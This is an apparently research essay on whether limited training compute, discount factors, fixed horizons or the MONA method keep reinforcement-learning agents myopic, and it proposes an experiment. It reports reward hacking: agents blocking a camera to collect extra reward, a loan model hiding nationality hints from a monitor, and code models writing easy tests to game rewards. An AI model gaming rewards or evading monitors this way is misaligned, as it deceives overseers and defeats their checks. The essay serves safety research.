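Economists face the same ambiguity when they study people. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model a perfectly patient person whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead they look. Such a person sensibly relies less on the noisier forecasts and more on what is typical. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the person acts as if discounting future events by

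D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the noise added per period, divided by the variance of the values being forecast. At α = 0.1, an event ten periods away has half the influence it would have with perfect foresight.

This apparent impatience shrinks when people have more experience or more time to think, and it would vanish if they were fully informed. Gabaix and Laibson also cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a foraging task with similar timing. The monkeys' preferences presumably hadn't changed between tasks. A short-sighted value function is similar, since its objective already includes the distant rewards and only the information is missing.

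### The best case for relying on compute

If the reach is shorter than the discount horizon, the learned values leave out some rewards that the objective counts. Value iteration from zero ignores a reward beyond the reach entirely, however large it is, whereas discounting only shrinks it. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its size, so a reward of 100,000 still counts as about 3.

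Several of the training runs discussed earlier meet this condition, if we treat their networks as tables. DQN met it for the first 8% of its training, and Rainbow with its usual settings met it throughout the Atari 100K benchmark. A language-model critic with γ = 1 and λ = 0 would also meet it on long answers.

Limited compute doesn't keep the value function short-sighted in many training runs. For most of DQN's training, the discount limited the horizon more than compute did. Language-model critics with λ = 1 receive the final reward as a target at every token, and GRPO has no critic. Relying on limited compute therefore requires first checking that the training method propagates rewards slowly.

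### More training and better training both remove the limit

The distance that reward information travels backward grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, at least with a constant step size and target-network rate. The most capable systems usually get the most training, so limited compute restricts their horizons the least, even though these are the systems researchers would most want it to restrict.

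A developer could cap the number of updates to keep the value function short-sighted. The cap would have to count all later training from the same weights, because each new run builds on the previous one. It would also limit learning about nearby rewards, since averaging out noise takes repeated updates. A developer willing to accept a cap could limit the horizon more directly with the fixed-horizon method of De Asis and colleagues.

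Improving the learning method can extend a value function's horizon just as adding compute can, for example by using a higher λ, backward replay or a direct solver. These changes leave the rewards and the discount factor the same, so someone reviewing only the objective would miss them.

Developers also have good reasons to make such changes, because slow propagation looks like a defect. When van Hasselt and colleagues adapted Rainbow to the Atari 100K benchmark, they raised the limit on its reach about thirtyfold to improve its score.

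There is no good reply to this objection. A developer could enforce a horizon by forbidding longer returns, higher λ and better replay in the training code, but setting the horizon explicitly would be simpler and easier to check.

### The limit leaks even while it lasts

Neural networks can exceed the tabular counts by generalising, as the critics in the long maze tasks did. TD training tends to weaken generalisation, which makes the counts more credible as estimates. But a safety measure that relies on limited compute needs an upper limit, and the counts don't provide one.

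Limited reach also doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer near-term rewards. States beyond the reach keep their initial values, and if those are high, the agent may head towards them. Initial values of zero can have the same effect when rewards are negative. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 1 and training stops after 50 sweeps. A route that takes 500 steps then has an estimated value of −50, so the agent will choose it over an exit with a reward of −100.

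A value function with limited reach misses distant penalties as well as distant rewards. If a developer gives a large negative reward for damage that appears 200 steps after the action that caused it, a value function with a reach of 50 steps won't include that penalty in its estimate for the action. All forms of myopia have this problem unless a signal closer to the action substitutes for the missing penalty.

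Finally, a value function that looks only a few steps ahead may still allow harm. A step in an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second, but elsewhere a step can be a computer command or a whole turn of writing. Some of the harmful strategies described below need only two steps. One backup is enough to connect the second step's reward to the first action, so no practical training run would be short enough to prevent them.

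Limiting training compute offers some protection against longer schemes, because they require a value function with a longer reach. But developers would have to know in advance how many steps the shortest harmful scheme takes, and keep the reach below that number while still training the agent to do useful work.

### Long-term behaviour without a long-range value function

A value function is only one way for an agent to take the future into account. A language model can write out a plan and follow it, even if its value function predicts no reward beyond the next sentence. It may have learned to plan from human text before reinforcement learning began. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, meaning short-sighted decision-making, and says that the first doesn't guarantee the second.

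The post describes several ways an agent could refrain from pressing the button while valuing only its present reward. One is superrationality, in which an agent expects similar agents facing the same choice to choose as it does. If the agent expects its earlier self to have reasoned the same way, it may conclude that if it refrains now, its earlier self also refrained, so it avoids the penalty this time. The agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if both it and its earlier self press, and 0 if both refrain.

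An agent may also be uncertain about its own position in time. Suppose pressing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. It should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, because the expected penalty then exceeds the reward of 1 for pressing. An agent that can't tell training from deployment might reason similarly.

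A myopic agent can also have the wrong aim. In the extreme case, it might want not to press the button, and so refrain without considering the future. Training could also produce a long-term aim because such an aim is simpler to represent than one with an end date. For example, "keep the server running" is simpler than "keep the server running until this episode ends".

Selection between training runs is a more practical concern. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests for it. In one, an agent with γ = 0 plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting always earns more reward in the current round, but cooperating increases the reward available in the next. A learner passes if it consistently defects.

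Ordinary learning algorithms generally passed, but adding population-based training could make them fail badly. This method trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that cooperate score higher over many rounds, so the method copies them, even though no learner's own update rewards later rounds. Counting sweeps wouldn't detect this effect, because selection acts directly on the total score without passing reward backward step by step. Choosing the best of several finished runs could have a similar but weaker effect.

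Q-learning also sometimes failed these tests without any outer selection. The following numbers show one way this could happen:

| Current action | Reward if the previous action was to cooperate | Reward if it was to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time, it gets an average reward of 2.7 when it cooperates and 1.3 when it defects. If it can't observe its last action, Q-learning with γ = 0 will assign a higher value to cooperating. The agent's habit correlates its current action with its last one, so Q-learning can favor a long-term strategy even when it only estimates immediate reward.

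Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate learners through several copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated content recommendation system, where it was meant to stop the learner from changing its users to make them easier to predict.

Limited training compute can keep a value function's reach short, which removes one source of training pressure towards long-term plans. A discount factor of zero also removes that pressure, and continues to do so however long training runs, so this benefit is no reason to prefer limited compute.

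### A discount or horizon set by design

At γ = 0, the TD target is just the immediate reward, so there is no bootstrapping to carry reward information backward. Longer returns, a higher λ, better replay and a direct solver all leave the target unchanged. More training only makes the estimate of the immediate reward more accurate.

A low but positive discount factor has most of the same advantages, except that a very large distant reward can still matter. A fixed horizon excludes all rewards beyond it and counts nearer ones in full. In both cases, a developer can read the intended limit from the training settings.

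The obvious drawback is that an agent trained only on immediate rewards may be useless for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by having an overseer supply the missing foresight. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent doesn't receive credit for any reward or approval that follows at later steps.

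The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. In a post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that an overseer provides through the reward from foresight that comes through optimisation. Training with the first kind favours only plans that make sense to the overseer, while training with the second can favour any plan that works, including plans nobody understands.

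This works only if the overseer bases approval on how good an action looks in advance, never on what happened afterwards. The overseer can ask the agent for an explanation or spend weeks researching the action's likely effects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has a training incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not those at later steps. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is.

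### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected learning about the first step.

In the programming setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a Python problem, then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well to show improvement.

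In the loan setting, the same type of model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4.

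The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01.

| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
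| Programming, 2 steps | Easy tests, high measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
| Loans, 2 steps | Average reward above 0.4, using hidden hints about nationality | Average reward of about 0.4, with no sign of using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox with PPO, up to 50 steps | 91.5% reward hacking, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0% reward hacking, 99.9% intended behaviour |

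The first two rows summarise ten and five runs per method, respectively. In the loan setting, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, that model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

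The Camera Dropbox percentages come from the released data, which Heath (2026) checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The percentages are less certain than they look, because Farquhar and colleagues showed the run with the highest measured reward out of three, and one of the three ordinary runs never learned to hack.

In another test, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. Limiting compute has no comparable effect, because a shorter run leaves more of any long-term strategy already in the starting weights.

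### The costs and gaps of MONA

MONA leaves the hardest part of the problem to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally if the overseer's approval is perfect. If the approval matches the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert. But an agent trained this way is unlikely to discover a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later admired.

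The approval must also not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the loan model did with each summary, hidden hints about nationality returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hints and correctly predict a high reward.

Building good approval automatically is difficult too. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that estimated the chances of intended and hacked behaviour. The best run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It had no reward hacking but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so any claim that a short training run made an agent safe calls for the same caution.

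MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming setting, the model could write code that listed the expected answer for each test, and it took a penalty on long programs to remove the incentive to do this. MONA doesn't rule out longer schemes either, because each step might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might plan a scheme at run time for reasons of its own.

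Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, since developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. It includes results in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 70% when the prompt asked it not to.

### What would make each limit fail

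| Source of short-sightedness | What would make it fail | Would a developer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited compute | More updates, better propagation, pretrained weights or generalisation | Probably not without measuring the reach, since the objective stays the same and scores may improve |
| Low discount factor | A higher γ or a very large distant reward | The setting is easy to check, the size of possible rewards less so |
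| Discount factor of zero | A higher γ, selection between runs, or habits that link past and present actions | The setting is easy to check, but the other causes need behavioural tests |
| Fixed horizon | A longer horizon, or a harmful plan that fits within it | The setting is easy to check, but the length of the shortest harmful plan is usually unknown |
| MONA | Approval that depends on outcomes, a longer horizon or a harmful single step | Developers can inspect how they produce the approval, though some dependence on outcomes is subtle |

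Planning at run time could get around any of these limits. The designed limits are still better than limited compute, because removing them usually takes a deliberate change to the objective or the approval, while the changes developers routinely make to improve performance also remove the compute limit.

### An experiment that would test compute-limited myopia

No published experiment appears to test limited training compute as a way to keep a neural value function safely myopic. The tabular version of Camera Dropbox comes closest. Farquhar and colleagues ran value iteration from zero for a chosen number of sweeps and then had the agent act on the result, which is the same calculation as stopping training early. More sweeps made the agent more likely to block the camera. Without approval, it needed more sweeps to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could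 use a longer horizon before it began to block it.

However, they treated the number of sweeps as a design choice, and a table can't generalise. A more direct test would use a neural critic and give the agent a choice of two routes. An honest route would give a reward of 1 after 20 steps, and a harmful one would give 10 after 1,000. At γ = 0.999, these are worth about 0.98 and 3.68 at the start, so a fully trained agent should take the harmful route. The training data would include many examples of both routes, so poor exploration couldn't explain a failure to find the harmful one.

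With one-step targets and a target network that moves at a rate of 0.005, a table would need at least 200,000 updates to carry information about the harmful reward back to the start. The experiment could compare these runs:

| Run | Updates | Tabular limit on reach | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step targets, unrelated codes for neighbouring states | 100,000 | 500 | Whether limited compute works without generalisation |
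| One-step targets, similar codes for neighbouring states | 100,000 | 500 | Whether generalisation defeats the limit |
| One-step targets, unrelated codes | 400,000 | 2,000 | Whether more training removes it |
| 10-step targets, unrelated codes | 100,000 | 5,000 | Whether a better method removes it at the same number of updates |

The researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and record how often the agent takes each route. They would then change the harmful reward and retrain to check whether the critic's values at the start also change. A run would count as evidence of safety only if the agent reliably completes the honest route, which excludes agents that avoid harm by failing at everything. Further runs on the same task with a low discount factor, a fixed horizon or MONA would show how much each designed limit reduces useful performance.
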